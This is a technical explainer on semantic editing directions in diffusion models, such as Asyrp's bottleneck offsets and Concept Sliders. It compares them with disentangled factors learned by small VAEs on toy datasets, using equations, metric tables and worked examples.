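# Semantic editing directions in large diffusion models, and how they compare with the factors learned by small VAEs

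## How diffusion models make images and what an editing direction is

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting with random noise and removing the noise over many steps. A semantic editing direction is a fixed change to the model's inner workings that alters one recognisable attribute of the image, such as a smile, a person's age or the rust on a piece of metal. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) gave an early and clear example in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. Using a model trained on celebrity portraits, they found an offset to its internal activations that made one photographed face smile. When they added the same offset while the model regenerated photographs of other people, those people smiled too. They did not change the model's weights, and the model had no text input, so the smiles could not have come from a prompt.

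Subtraction can also produce an editing direction. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) recorded the model's activations for a smiling face and an unsmiling one and took the difference. They added a fifth of that difference while the model generated a third face, which came out smiling. The way the model turns noise into a picture explains why adding a fixed list of numbers can make this edit, and why it may also cause changes the editor didn't want.

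### Adding noise and predicting it

Training starts by spoiling clean images. Write $x_0$ for the clean image and $\epsilon$ for noise from a standard normal distribution, one value per pixel and colour channel. The noisy image at timestep $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep to nearly 0 at timestep $T$, and $T$ is often 1,000. Where $\alpha_t = 0.25$, for instance, the noisy image is half the clean image plus 0.87 times the noise. (This is the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*; other texts, such as *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023), write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the same quantity.)

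The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and returns a noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, averaged over images, noises and timesteps. There is no other task. But a noise prediction also yields an estimate of the clean image, because one can solve the equation above for $x_0$:

$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

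Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one step until $t$ reaches 0:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t + \sigma_t z_t, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The first term adds the current estimate of the clean image. The second, $D_t$, adds the predicted noise back at a slightly lower level than before, so it points back towards the noisy image $x_t$. The third adds fresh random noise, $z_t$. Kwon and colleagues note from earlier work that early steps settle the broad content and late steps the fine detail, so the choice of timesteps for an edit matters.

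Song and colleagues' DDIM sampler sets $\sigma_t$ to zero, which removes the fresh noise and makes every step deterministic. The starting noise alone then determines the finished image, so an experimenter can generate the same face with and without an offset and attribute every difference to the offset. The experimenter can also run the process backwards from a real photograph to compute a starting noise that reproduces it almost exactly. Kwon and colleagues used this method to edit pictures of real people.

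DDIM also works on existing models without retraining (*Generative Models*, 2026). The training loss depends only on how $x_t$ relates to the clean image, so the sampler can use a different relation between $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, and it can skip timesteps. Song and colleagues reported good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM, the older stochastic sampler, which corresponds to one particular non-zero choice of $\sigma_t$.

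The split into $P_t$ and $D_t$ matters because the noise prediction enters the step twice, with opposite signs. If an edit shifts the prediction by $\Delta\epsilon$, then under DDIM the next image shifts by

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon .$$

If $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.5005$, the two terms in the bracket are about 0.7068 and 0.7075, so they nearly cancel and almost none of the shift remains. Kwon and colleagues made this argument in general form, and their method, Asyrp, therefore changes only $P_t$. Their proof covers a single step, though, and small remainders can add up over many steps. Haas and colleagues applied their bottleneck offsets to both $P_t$ and $D_t$ and still got working edits. They found that Asyrp mainly amplifies the effect, and that a stronger offset gives much the same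 result.

### The U-Net and its bottleneck

In these models, a U-Net predicts the noise. It shrinks the image to a small feature map and then expands it again. In the CelebA portrait model of Haas and colleagues, the image enters as 3 colour channels of 256×256 pixels. Successive blocks halve the width and height and raise the number of channels, until the smallest feature map, called the bottleneck, has 512 channels on an 8×8 grid. The bottleneck holds 32,768 numbers, a sixth of the image's 196,608, but it has far fewer positions than the image and many more numbers at each.

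Kwon and colleagues named the space of these activations h-space. One image passes through the U-Net once per timestep, so its complete record in h-space is $T$ feature maps, or about 33 million numbers if $T$ is 1,000. A "direction" in h-space can contain just as many numbers, all scaled by a single adjustable multiplier.

Skip connections carry feature maps from the shrinking half of the U-Net directly to the stage of the same size in the expanding half, so fine detail need not pass through the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues showed this effect by swapping the complete bottleneck records of two generated portraits while holding all the random noise fixed. High-level traits such as gender switched between the portraits, while the backgrounds stayed where they were. The bottleneck thus carries much of what a viewer would say about the person, but leaves out much of the other detail in the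 image.

### Text prompts, guidance and latent diffusion

The portrait model takes no prompt. Text-to-image models need a way for words to reach the U-Net, and Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, built one that later systems kept. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of vectors with one per token; in their model the list has 77 vectors of 1,280 numbers each. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net then read it by computing

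$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V ,$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the image features, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text embedding, and $d$ is the length of a query vector. In words: for each position in the feature map, the layer works out a weight for every token and adds up the tokens' values with those weights. The noise prediction now depends on the prompt $c$ as well, and becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$.

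Most such models also use classifier-free guidance, which comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the condition (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in text-to-image models) with an empty token at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During generation they exaggerate the difference:

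$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

A larger $w$ gives images that fit the condition better but vary less. In Rombach and colleagues' model of ImageNet classes, a guidance scale of 1.5 raised precision (roughly, the share of generated images that look like real ones) from 0.71 to 0.87 and lowered recall (the share of the real images' variety that the model covers) from 0.62 to 0.48. The bracketed term in the formula resembles an edit, but the network recomputes it for each image and timestep, whereas an editing direction stays the same.

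Rombach and colleagues also ran the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder first turns a 256×256 colour image into a 32×32 grid with 4 numbers at each position. The U-Net removes noise from that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion works this way, and its users call the autoencoder "the VAE".

Stable Diffusion compresses images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), but this VAE differs from the small ones used as a standard of comparison for editing directions. A VAE adds to its reconstruction error a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) term, that pulls its latent units towards a standard normal distribution. Rombach and colleagues gave this term a weight of about one millionth, because they wanted faithful reconstructions and needed the penalty only to keep the latent values from growing arbitrarily large. The result is in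 effect a small four-channel picture, and nothing in the training encourages any one of its 4,096 numbers to represent a smile. The small VAEs encode toy images in a handful of latent units under a much heavier penalty, so a single unit sometimes corresponds to a single known factor.

### Where a direction can be added

An edit can be applied at four main places in these parts of the model. In each case, $v$ or $\Delta W$ is the direction and the multiplier $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. A negative $\gamma$ should reverse the edit.

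| Place | Edited quantity | Size of the direction in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | $x_T + \gamma v$ | 3×256×256 (CelebA portraits) |
| Bottleneck activations | $h_t + \gamma v_t$ | 512×8×8 at each timestep (CelebA portraits) |
| Text embedding | $e + \gamma v$ | up to 77×1,280 (early latent diffusion) |
| Weights | $W + \gamma\,\Delta W$ | as large as the weight matrices it changes |

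The starting noise is an awkward place to define an editing direction, even though it determines the final image under DDIM. Haas and colleagues computed a smile direction as the average difference between smiling and unsmiling examples, once in the starting noise and once at the bottleneck. The bottleneck direction settled after a few labelled examples, while the direction in the starting noise needed more than 200 for a similar result. They judged this by eye from sample images, but the gap is wide.

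A change to the text embedding affects the image only through cross-attention, so it requires a model that takes text. A change to the weights has the broadest effect, because it alters the network for every image and prompt while it is switched on. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) trains such changes as LoRAs, in which the weight change $\Delta W$ is the product of two thin matrices.

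### What the usual measures miss

Studies of editing directions rely on two automatic measures. The first uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The CLIP score change is the edited image's score against a prompt that describes the edit, such as "old person", minus the original image's score against the same prompt. A positive number means that the edit brought the image closer to the prompt. Because the prompt mentions only the intended attribute, the number is a poor measure of anything else that changed.

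CLIP also has a second job in this field, which weakens it as a judge. Kwon and colleagues searched for their offsets by minimising

$$1 - \frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|},$$

where $\Delta I$ is the change in CLIP's embedding of the image and $\Delta T$ the change between CLIP's embeddings of two texts, for example "face" and "smiling face". An offset that comes out of this search will tend to do well when CLIP grades it, including where CLIP is wrong about what a smile looks like.

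The second measure, LPIPS, is a perceptual distance between the original and edited images, computed from the features of a trained vision network. A lower value means the edit changed the image less. An edit that does nothing scores zero, so LPIPS means little without a measure of whether the edit worked. It also doesn't identify what changed, since a new hat and a new face can both produce a large distance.

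A comparison by Gandikota and colleagues shows that both measures fall short. They trained three versions of an age slider and checked how often each one also changed a person's race or gender. They call this rate interference.

| Version of the age slider | CLIP score change | LPIPS | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without protection of other attributes | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
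| Without the low-rank constraint | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Removing the protection lowered the CLIP score change by about a seventh, while interference more than tripled. Judged by CLIP score alone, the slider would have seemed only slightly weaker. LPIPS also changed, but it did not rank the versions correctly by interference. The slider without the low-rank constraint has the worst LPIPS but about half the interference of the unprotected one. Detecting changes in race or gender therefore requires measuring them directly.

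A direction can therefore score well on both measures and still change more than its name suggests. Haas and colleagues give the example of an eyeglasses direction that also makes people look older, because glasses and age go together in the training photographs. Researchers can test for this exactly on toy images, where shape, colour and position were varied independently, by checking whether a latent unit changes with one factor and no other. Photographs of faces come with no such list of factors, so it is an open question whether the directions in large diffusion models behave like separate factors, each changing only one property in any image, or only like useful edits, which produce a smile on most faces but also change whatever usually goes with smiling.

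## Experiments with known factors: small VAEs on toy images

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trained small VAEs on two datasets of images drawn by a program, so every property that varies in them is known. dSprites, which they call 2D Shapes, has black-and-white images of one flat shape, with 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs once, which makes 737,280 images of 64×64 pixels. 3D Shapes has 480,000 colour images of a solid object in a simple scene, with 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 orientations, and 10 colours each for the object, the wall and the floor. The factors in each dataset are uncorrelated, unlike glasses and age in portraits.

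Researchers call a code "disentangled" if each latent unit responds to only one factor. The VAE was not designed to produce such a code, and much of the research is about why it sometimes does.

### The VAE objective and two changes to it

The encoder of a VAE turns an image $x$ into a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent unit $j$. Small VAEs often have ten units. Training draws a value $z_j$ for each unit from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder rebuilds the image from those values. Averaged over the images, training maximises

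$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The second is the KL penalty, where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's output and $p(z)$ is the standard normal distribution. For each unit, the penalty equals $\tfrac12(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1)$. A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is pure noise and has no penalty, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.3. Training therefore keeps a unit informative only if it improves the reconstruction by more than its penalty, and the other units become noise.

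β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a number $\beta$ greater than 1. Kim and Mnih explain the effect by splitting the average penalty in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and $I(x;z)$ is the amount of information a code holds about its image. A larger $\beta$ makes the units more independent of one another by penalizing the second term more heavily. It also penalizes the first term more, so the codes hold less information about their images and the reconstructions get worse.

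FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih's own method, leaves the KL penalty at its normal weight and adds a penalty on dependence alone:

$$-\,\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

This quantity, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the units are statistically independent over the dataset. Computing it directly would require a pass through all the images at each evaluation, so Kim and Mnih estimate it with a second network. They shuffle the values of each unit separately across a batch of codes, which destroys any dependence between units. The second network is trained to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and the penalty grows as it gets better at this. A total correlation of zero does not guarantee a useful code, because an encoder that outputs only noise also achieves it.

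### Latent traversals and a worked score

Researchers usually use a latent traversal to see what a unit does. They encode an image, vary one unit while holding the others fixed, and decode each result. If the unit is aligned with horizontal position, the shape moves sideways and nothing else changes. This is the same operation as adding a multiple of a direction in a diffusion model, except that the direction runs along a single axis. Traversals expose failures well, but Kim and Mnih point out that a fair comparison of methods would require someone to inspect many traversals, over many images and training runs, and the judgment would still be subjective.

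"Disentangling by Factorising" proposes the FactorVAE score. It fixes one factor, such as size, and draws a batch of images in which everything else varies at random. It then encodes the batch and divides each unit's values by that unit's standard deviation over the dataset. A unit that follows only size will have zero variance, so the unit with the lowest variance gets one vote for size. After many such rounds for every factor, it assigns each unit to the factor for which that unit has the most votes. The score is the share of votes that match this assignment.

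Suppose a model has three units, the data have three factors, and each factor gets ten rounds:

| Fixed factor | Votes for unit 1 | Votes for unit 2 | Votes for unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Size | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Orientation | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Unit 1 is assigned to horizontal position, unit 2 to size and unit 3 to orientation. This assignment accounts for 10 + 10 + 4 of the 30 votes, so the score is 0.80. That seems high given that no unit reliably follows orientation.

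The metric introduced with β-VAE is even easier to score well on. It trains a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from differences between codes, and the classifier can identify one factor missing from the codes by ruling out the others. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE trained on dSprites that did not encode orientation at all but still scored 100% (they left shape out of this test).

Their own score also fails to penalize duplicate units. If two units both follow size, both have zero variance when size is fixed, and either can receive the vote without lowering the score. The mutual information gap does detect duplicates. For each factor, it is the difference in information about that factor between the most informative unit and the second most informative. If those two units are duplicates, the gap is zero.

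### FactorVAE against β-VAE

On dSprites, FactorVAE's best average score over ten random seeds was about 0.82, compared with about 0.73 for β-VAE, at nearly the same reconstruction error. In traversals of the best runs, each model had units for horizontal position, vertical position and size, but orientation and shape remained mixed, more so in β-VAE. If the first three factors had scored perfectly, orientation and shape would have averaged about 0.55 under FactorVAE and 0.33 under β-VAE. Shape is difficult partly because it has only three possible values, which a normally distributed unit represents poorly.

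On 3D Shapes, the best run of each method scored 1.00, and its traversals changed one factor at a time. The methods' best average scores were also similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was about 1.5% lower. Other runs of both methods failed to separate shape from size. A small VAE can therefore separate all six factors of a simple scene without labels, but it doesn't do so reliably.

### Why the data cannot fix the axes

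This unreliability has a mathematical basis. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method is guaranteed to find the true factors from images alone without assumptions about both the model and the data.

Two latent units are enough to see why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables that set the horizontal and vertical position of a shape. Now define

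$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The rotated variables are also independent standard normals. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so the images give no basis for preferring either set of variables. But moving $\hat z_1$ alone now shifts the shape diagonally, and fixing the horizontal position leaves each unit with half its variance, so the FactorVAE score drops from 1 to one half.

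The theorem extends this to any set of independent latent variables with a density, including uniform ones, for which a plain rotation wouldn't work. There are infinitely many ways to mix the variables so that every new one depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. Locatello and colleagues note that unsupervised methods may still succeed in practice if their built-in biases happen to suit the data.

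One such preference explains why VAEs do better than the symmetry suggests. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced it to a computational shortcut in which the encoder outputs a variance for each unit but no correlations between units. The noise it adds is therefore always aligned with the axes, so the training loss depends on which way the axes point.

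Their example has a decoder with two units. A step in unit 1 changes the output by a vector of squared length 50, and a step in unit 2 by one of squared length 3. Noise in the units therefore adds an expected error of $50\sigma_1^2+3\sigma_2^2$. The KL penalty limits the total precision, which the example represents by fixing $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$ at 1. The smallest possible error is then $2\sqrt{50\cdot3}\approx24.5$, with most of the noise in unit 2, where it affects the output less. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest error to 52.4. Training therefore favours units with unequal effects on the output. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, with the average reconstruction held fixed, the best arrangement has the units' effects at right angles near each image. Principal component analysis (PCA), which later studies applied to h-space,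 also finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much variance they capture.

To test the account, they removed the shortcut by using a full covariance matrix, which lets the noise point in any direction. β-VAE's score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. (The score is a version of the mutual information gap, so these numbers are not comparable with FactorVAE scores.) This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the mechanism sorts directions by their effect on pixels and has little to do with meaning. If two factors change the image equally strongly and at right angles, every rotation of the two gives the same loss, so this effect does not favor the factors themselves.

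### Seeds, settings and the choice of a run

Locatello and colleagues tested how much the choice of method matters. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six VAE-based methods with six penalty strengths each and 50 random seeds per strength. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Seeds mattered enough that a run with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting. No method, including FactorVAE, was consistently best.

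This would matter less if users could recognise good runs, but every score Locatello and colleagues examined requires known factors. Reconstruction error and other label-free quantities did not reliably identify good models. Settings that worked on one dataset were little help on another. When the researchers chose a setting by its score and tried it with a new seed, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and metric. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the metric also changed.

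They also noticed that most of the penalties apply to the noisy samples $z$, whereas researchers read the code from the means $\mu$. As the penalty grew, the samples generally became less correlated and the means more correlated. The scores are also open to doubt. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that metrics do not always agree on which codes are disentangled.

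*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) recommends training a VAE several times and matching units across runs before interpreting them, because the unit that follows size in one run may be in a different position in the next. It also proposes an index of separation that needs no known factors, and reports that the index agrees well with the label-based scores. If that agreement holds on other data, the index would make it easier to choose a run, but the theorem's requirement for assumptions would remain.

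### Factors that lie along directions, and factors that are not lines

A low score can also mean that the factors are in the code but not on its axes. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) looked for the directions of such factors in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*. They encoded a batch of images that shared the same value of one factor and took the direction in which the codes varied least. They repeated this for many values and combined the results into one direction per factor. Then they computed the mutual information gap along these directions instead of along the axes.

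| Model on 3D Shapes (ten seeds) | Gap along single units | Gap along the directions found |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AVAE | 0.08 | 0.67 |

β-TCVAE penalises the same total correlation as FactorVAE but estimates it differently. AVAE matches the overall distribution of codes to the normal distribution without adding noise to individual codes, so it lacks the shortcut that Rolínek and colleagues identified. Judged by its units, it looks like the worst of the three. Judged by directions, it is clearly the best, and its six directions are almost perpendicular. The result bears on diffusion models, where nobody expects a single number among the 32,768 at the bottleneck to represent a smile. But Saha and colleagues used the factor labels both to find the directions and to grade them. Their result shows that clean directions exist in the code, and leaves open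 how anyone would find them without labels.

Some factors cannot be represented by a straight direction. In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020) rendered two 3D models, the Stanford Bunny and Dragon, in every possible pose and lit from every side. (The "diffusion" in the title is a random walk over data points, not a method of image generation.) Turning an object forwards and then sideways leaves it in a different pose from turning it sideways and then forwards. Adding two vectors gives the same sum in either order, so no set of additive directions can represent free rotation in three dimensions. At best, rotation as a whole can occupy one group of dimensions and lighting another.

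β-VAE did not manage that either. Pfau and colleagues applied their own algorithm, which searches for such groups, to the codes of a β-VAE with eight units. The average angle between the groups it found and the true ones was 1.30 for the Bunny and 1.15 for the Dragon, where guessing gives about 1.26. Applied to the true pose and lighting variables, the same algorithm had an error of about 0.02, so the fault lay with the codes. Earlier datasets of 3D objects had hidden the difficulty, because they let objects turn about one axis and tilt only a little.

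### Training a diffusion model to separate factors

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DisDiff*, set out to get separate factors from a diffusion model instead of a VAE. They take a trained model without text input and train two further networks around it. An encoder turns the clean image into several vectors $z^1,\dots,z^N$, ideally one per factor. A second network, $G$, turns each vector into a correction to the noise prediction:

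$$\epsilon_S = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\sum_{c\in S} G(x_t,z^c,t),$$

where $S$ is the set of vectors in use. With all the vectors in use, the corrected prediction has to match the true noise, so that the vectors together describe the whole image.

Two more losses separate the vectors. At each training step, Yang and colleagues pick one vector, $z^c$, and estimate the clean image twice, once with no correction and once with the correction from $z^c$ alone. They then run the encoder on both estimates. The invariant loss penalises any change in the vectors other than vector $c$. The variant loss rewards the correction for bringing vector $c$ closer to its value in the original image. Together, the losses train each correction to change only its own factor, as measured by the encoder, and no part of the training uses labels.

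The table gives the FactorVAE score first, then DCI, a metric that is high when each unit helps predict only one factor. Cars3D contains rendered cars, and MPI3D contains 3D scenes recorded under controlled conditions. Each value is the mean of ten runs.

| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.906 / 0.161 | 0.840 / 0.611 | 0.152 / 0.240 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.855 / 0.140 | 0.873 / 0.613 | 0.179 / 0.237 |
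| DisDiff | 0.976 / 0.232 | 0.902 / 0.723 | 0.617 / 0.337 |

DisDiff scores higher than both VAEs in every comparison. On 3D Shapes, its lead over β-TCVAE in FactorVAE score is smaller than the spread between runs, so the DCI result is more convincing there. On MPI3D the lead is large. The losses clearly contribute to the result. The 3D Shapes score falls to 0.782 without the invariant loss, to 0.810 without the variant loss, and to 0.653 without either.

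But the winning version owes its score partly to an autoencoder, which compresses the images before diffusion is applied. The version that works directly on pixels scored 0.783, below both VAEs, and Yang and colleagues say that shape and size are hard to learn in pixel space. The scores also need careful interpretation because DisDiff represents each factor by a vector instead of a single unit, so Yang and colleagues reduced the vectors with PCA before scoring them. The vectors they illustrate for 3D Shapes cover orientation, shape and the three colours, but not size.

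DisDiff's lead almost disappears on celebrity portraits, whose true factors are unknown. It scored 0.305 on TAD, a disentanglement metric, against 0.299 for InfoDiffusion, another diffusion-based method. Yang and colleagues add that people may not be able to interpret vectors found without guidance in natural images.

DisDiff also does not supply fixed editing directions, because the network $G$ computes a new correction for every noisy image and every timestep. It is evidence that extra training can build separate factors into a diffusion model's output, but it does not show whether an ordinary diffusion model already contains them as fixed directions.

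### Five criteria from the toy experiments

The toy work gives precise tests for that question. In a diffusion model, a direction takes the place of the latent unit.

| Criterion | What it requires | How small VAEs do |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per factor | One unit, and only one, follows each factor | Met in the best runs; in others a factor often spreads over several units |
| No side effects | Moving the unit changes no other factor | Met for position and size on dSprites in good runs; shape and orientation stay mixed |
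| Coverage of all factors | Every factor in the data has a unit | Met in the best runs on 3D Shapes, not on dSprites |
| Same meaning everywhere | The unit has the same effect whatever the other factors are | Met in the best runs on 3D Shapes; the PCA-like effect acts near each image and does not guarantee it |
| Discovery without labels | Nobody needs to know the factors in advance | Met in training, but not in choosing a good run |

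Small VAEs are therefore a less perfect standard than their reputation suggests. A lucky training run on 3D Shapes comes close to meeting the first four criteria, but researchers need the factor labels to recognize such a run.

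## Experiments that shift the U-Net's bottleneck activations

In the toy experiments, researchers knew the factors and looked for latent units that matched them. Kwon and colleagues instead named an attribute in words, then searched for a change to the bottleneck activations that would produce it in a photograph. They called their 2022 method Asyrp, short for "asymmetric reverse process". *FLUID* (2025), a method for disguising people's identities in photographs, still uses Asyrp's editing step unchanged.

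### How Asyrp finds an offset and applies it

Suppose the edit is a smile. The search needs two texts, "face" and "smiling face", and a set of photographs that DDIM has converted back into starting noise. At each timestep, the U-Net processes the noisy image twice, once normally and once with an offset $\Delta h_t$ added to its bottleneck activations. Each pass gives a noise prediction, and so an estimate of the clean image. If $P_t^{\text{source}}$ is the normal estimate and $P_t^{\text{edit}}$ the shifted one, the search minimises

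$$\lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\,L_{\text{direction}}+\lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\big|P_t^{\text{edit}}-P_t^{\text{source}}\big| .$$

Here $L_{\text{direction}}$ is the directional CLIP loss, which compares the change from the normal estimate to the shifted one with the change from "face" to "smiling face". It compares only directions, so a faint smile can score as well as a broad one. The second term penalises changes to the pixels, which makes the search less likely to swap in a different, smiling person. Kwon and colleagues relax this penalty for drastic edits by setting its weight to three times the CLIP similarity of the two texts, which is about 2.7 for a smile and 1.3 for a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo.

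To edit an image, Asyrp then replaces the normal denoising step with

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t(h_t+\Delta h_t)+D_t(h_t).$$

The method uses the shifted activations to estimate the clean image, but the original activations to compute the term that points back to the noisy image. It is named for this asymmetry, which requires two passes through the U-Net at every edited step.

Optimising a separate offset for every timestep works, but it takes many iterations and a carefully tuned learning rate. Kwon and colleagues therefore trained a small network for each attribute that takes $h_t$ and $t$ as input and outputs $\Delta h_t$. It consists of two 1×1 convolutions, which apply the same calculation at each of the 64 positions in the bottleneck's 8×8 grid. The network's output depends on $h_t$ and so differs from image to image, which means that Asyrp in its usual form does not quite use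 a direction in the sense of a fixed change. This leaves open whether a fixed offset can replace the network's output.

The offset acts only during the early steps, from timestep $T$ down to a timestep $t_{\text{edit}}$. As denoising proceeds, the estimate $P_t$ comes to resemble the finished image, and the LPIPS distance between them falls. Editing stops when the average distance reaches 0.33 times the CLIP similarity of the two texts (a simplified form of the original rule). Edits that require a larger change therefore get more steps:

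| Edit | CLIP similarity of the texts | LPIPS at which editing stops | $t_{\text{edit}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling face | 0.899 | 0.30 | 513 |
| Pixar style | 0.667 | 0.22 | 446 |
| Frida Kahlo self-portrait | 0.443 | 0.15 | 321 |

The smile edit therefore runs for about half of the 1,000 timesteps. Stopping too early leaves the face almost unchanged, and continuing too long degrades it. Kwon and colleagues chose the value 0.33 by trial and used it for all five of their datasets. After $t_{\text{edit}}$, denoising continues normally. On faces, they add fresh random noise at each of the last 167 timesteps to remove the slight graininess that DDIM leaves.

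Training one attribute took a single pass over 1,000 samples with 40 denoising steps, or about 20 minutes on three RTX 3090 graphics cards. For final images with 1,000 steps, each offset was multiplied by 40/1,000 to keep the total shift the same. The experiments used frozen diffusion models of celebrity portraits (CelebA-HQ), churches and bedrooms (LSUN), dogs (AFHQ) and painted portraits (MetFaces), with three U-Net designs. Some edits went beyond the training images, such as turning a church into a department store or a person into a Neanderthal.

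### The comparison with DiffusionCLIP

Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare edits made by Asyrp with those made by DiffusionCLIP, an earlier method that fine-tunes the whole diffusion model for each attribute. Participants judged 40 sets of images. The table gives the share of answers that favoured Asyrp.

| Edits | Image quality | Natural-looking attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
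| Faces: smiling, sad | 98.4% | 88.1% | 94.9% |
| Faces: Pixar, Neanderthal | 71.6% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Churches: department store, ancient, wooden | 73.2% | 71.8% | 76.8% |

Kwon and colleagues' largest lead over DiffusionCLIP, on smiling and sad faces, is also their least reliable result. DiffusionCLIP's developers had released no models for those edits, so Kwon and colleagues trained their own. For the other edits they used the official models, and their lead was much smaller. The participants also did not rate whether anything else about the person had changed.

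Segmentation consistency, an automatic measure of how well regions such as hair and skin keep their places after an edit, partly fills that gap. DiffusionCLIP scored higher than Asyrp on all five facial attributes, with 91.4% against 89.0% for smiling and 89.9% against 76.5% for the Pixar style. Kwon and colleagues argue that good edits sometimes have to move regions, and a smile does change the shape of the mouth. But a tan doesn't require any region to move, and DiffusionCLIP still led there by 92.9% to 85.7%. Asyrp had higher directional CLIP similarity for every attribute, but its training optimises that same quantity.

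### Five claimed properties

The larger claim is that h-space behaves like a space of meanings. Kwon and colleagues list five properties in support:

| Property | What they did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect on different images | Optimised an offset on one face and added it to others, which also smiled | Example images |
| Linear scaling | Multiplied a smile offset by a range of numbers, including negative ones that training never used | Example images |
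| Addition | Added the offsets for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" and got all three changes | Example images |
| Robustness | Added random shifts as long as the smile offset, and the faces stayed realistic | Example images and a plot of image damage against shift size |
| Consistency over timesteps | Replaced the separate offsets with their average over images and timesteps | Example images, plus distances between the offsets |

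The evidence for the first three consists only of pictures, but the pictures showing the same effect on different images include a useful control. An offset to the noise prediction, optimised on one face in the same way, distorted the other faces. The mean bottleneck offset over 20 images worked about as well as an offset computed for each image, so on faces a fixed direction can largely replace the network that computes those offsets.

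Shifting the bottleneck activations worked less well on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects and animals. Kwon and colleagues found that h-space, the space of these activations, does not divide neatly by class. Images of a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different activations, so the researchers had to collect similar images before they could learn an edit.

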